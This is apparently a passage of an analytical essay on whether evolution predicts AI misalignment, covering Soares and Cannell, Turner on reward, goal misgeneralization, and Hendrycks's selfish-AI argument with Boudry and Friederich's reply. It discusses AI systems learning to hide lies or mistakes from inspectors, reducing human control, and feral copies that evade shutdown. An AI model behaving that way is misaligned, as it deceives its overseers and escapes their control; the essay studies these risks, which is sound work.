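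Soares argues that two goals can lead to the same actions in ordinary conditions but to different ones when someone pursues one of them with much greater power. An AI that cared about human welfare only as much as people care about genetic fitness might eventually invent a way to get what it wants without serving human welfare, much as contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. Cannell objects that predictions about the future are not evidence about how evolution has gone so far. This is a fair objection to the claim that humans will turn out to be an evolutionary failure, but Soares's claim about motives doesn't need a prediction, because people already pass up easy ways of having more descendants. Soares and Cannell can both be right, since a species can multiply even though few of its members are trying to spread their genes.

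### The argument under each reading

On the literal reading, the first premise is true only in the sense that selection increases a population's mean fitness while fitnesses stay constant. That is too weak to support "this one thing and nothing else". Biologists use several measures of fitness, selection sometimes lowers the population's mean fitness, and drift and mutation also affected which genes humans have. Hubinger and colleagues require an optimizer to explicitly represent its objective, so selection is not strictly an optimizer by their definition.

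On the as-if reading, we imagine natural selection as an engineer who wanted people to spread their genes and could influence them only through DNA. This engineer would probably not have made people *want* to spread their genes. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a child who wanted only that would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later. A child who dislikes pain learns to avoid stubbing a toe much faster. Early humans also could not learn about DNA from their senses, so their genomes would have had to encode the idea.

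The as-if reading therefore predicts roughly the desires people have, such as those for food and sex. The reading has a limit, because these desires reliably promote reproduction only in conditions like those in which they evolved, and contraception changes those conditions. On this reading, human desires look like a reasonable design for past conditions, and people's lack of a conscious desire for fitness does not show that the design failed.

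If talk of evolution's goals is metaphorical, it has to be restated in terms of causes. People whose brains led them to eat, mate and look after children left more descendants, who inherited similar brains. This could happen without anyone having a concept of genetic fitness. When contraceptives became available, many people with the same desires had sex without having children.

This restatement is enough to support the conclusion worded with "may". Selection by a criterion need not produce a mind that represents the criterion, or one that keeps satisfying it when conditions change. Even *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts this. Saying that "humans betrayed evolution" adds nothing, because evolution never asked for anything or relied on anyone. Soares agrees that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want anything.

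The restated argument does not show how often such mismatches occur, because human evolution is a single case. Human evolution also differs from AI training in ways that could matter. Selection changes genomes, and each brain then develops and learns for itself, whereas training directly sets the parameters of the network people will use. Our ancestors also had no concept of a gene, while a language model can learn from its training text what developers want and how they train models.

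Yudkowsky expects readers to bring up such differences and regards them as rationalizations, because human evolution is the only known case in which an outer optimization process produced general intelligence. But a single case can prove only that something is possible, not that it is likely, and it is a poorer guide the more it differs from the case we want to predict. One participant in the discussion of Cannell's essay argues that evolution shows a trained system need not want what its training rewarded, but is weak evidence of how often training fails badly, which depends on the learning algorithm. Experiments on trained AI systems are more direct evidence.

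### Was the model trained to want reward?

In reinforcement learning, a person or program scores what a system does, and an algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is called the reward. People therefore say that developers trained a model "to want reward" or "to maximize reward". In "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that reward determines how training changes a network, but that the network won't necessarily pursue reward.

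The arithmetic of a simple algorithm called REINFORCE makes this clearer. Suppose a network has one parameter, which sets its probability p of turning left, and it has just turned left. The algorithm changes the parameter by:

change = learning rate × reward × (1 − p)

If p starts at 50 percent, the learning rate is 0.1, and the parameter sets p through the standard S-shaped logistic curve, then a reward of 10 raises p to about 62 percent, a reward of 1 raises it to about 51 percent, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged. Reward is a multiplier, much as fitness is in the rule for the moths. The calculation is the same whether or not the network contains a representation of reward.

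*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives an example of what a system may learn instead. Researchers trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the corner, as it had been rewarded for doing during training.

In causal terms, "the model was trained to want reward" means only that training strengthened whatever had led to high scores. For some models, that may include a desire for reward. A model that works out what its grader will score highly, and does it, will often score well, so training can strengthen that habit too. Turner's argument shows that this method of training doesn't necessarily produce a desire for reward, but a particular model may still have one.

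### Will selection make AI selfish?

Another argument is that AI systems will themselves evolve. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Companies will use many different AI agents, copy the successful ones and drop the rest, which satisfies Lewontin's conditions. If one company tells its agents never to break the law and a less responsible one tells its own agents not to get caught, the second company's agents have more options, so Hendrycks expects them generally to do better and spread. A great many generations could pass within a human lifetime, because developers or the AI systems themselves can copy and edit software very quickly.

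*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, calls AI traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. The word can mislead, because an AI can be selfish in this sense without having a selfish motive, just as a gene can. For example, an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable systems counts as selfish because it reduces human control.

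In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks uses two meanings of "natural selection". The first covers any process that meets Lewontin's minimal conditions, including artificial breeding. The second is blind selection, in which nobody chooses who reproduces, and the expectation of selfishness comes from this second meaning. Breeders have made many kinds of dog meek and obedient, partly by killing aggressive animals or not letting them breed, but they bred some fighting dogs to be vicious. Lewontin's conditions hold in both cases, and the outcome depends on what the breeders want.

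Boudry and Friederich consider today's AI systems domesticated in this sense, because people decide which ones to develop and release. This doesn't make the systems safe, since an army could breed AI for killing. They also use Godfrey-Smith's framework to argue that AI development is far from a typical Darwinian process. Companies borrow ideas from their competitors as well as from their own earlier products, and engineers can redesign a system from scratch instead of changing it gradually.

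Boudry and Friederich also consider it misleading, but not strictly wrong, to say that a cocker spaniel's selfish genes manipulate people into breeding more spaniels by making the dogs cute, because the breeders' preferences already explain the floppy ears. The same is true of the claim that a popular AI system is manipulating its customers, if all it does is meet their needs.

Hendrycks could answer that competition prevents companies from choosing carefully. Boudry and Friederich reply that aviation became safer in a competitive market because passengers cared about safety and governments regulated it. They concede that AI is harder to regulate, since it has many more uses and its developers understand less about how it works. The direction of selection therefore depends on details of the market. Suppose that agents willing to break the law earn 10 percent more than others, and each year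 companies copy agents in proportion to their earnings. If regulators shut down 20 percent of the lawbreakers each year, the ratio of lawbreakers to law-abiding agents changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.8, or 0.88, so lawbreakers become rarer. If regulators shut down only 5 percent, the factor is 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, so lawbreakers become more common.

Intelligent selectors can also favor traits they don't want, because they can choose only by what they see. If inspectors reject every system they catch lying, they select for honesty, but also for lies that are hard to detect. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so hiding cannot explain how selfishness began. This is true of deliberate scheming, but a system with no prior selfish aim could learn to conceal its mistakes because systems that concealed them passed more inspections.

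Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI systems that "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing time and money. Nobody would then choose which systems to copy. If the copies varied, those better at obtaining resources and avoiding shutdown would become more common, for the same reason that the drug-resistant virus took over in the treated macaque.
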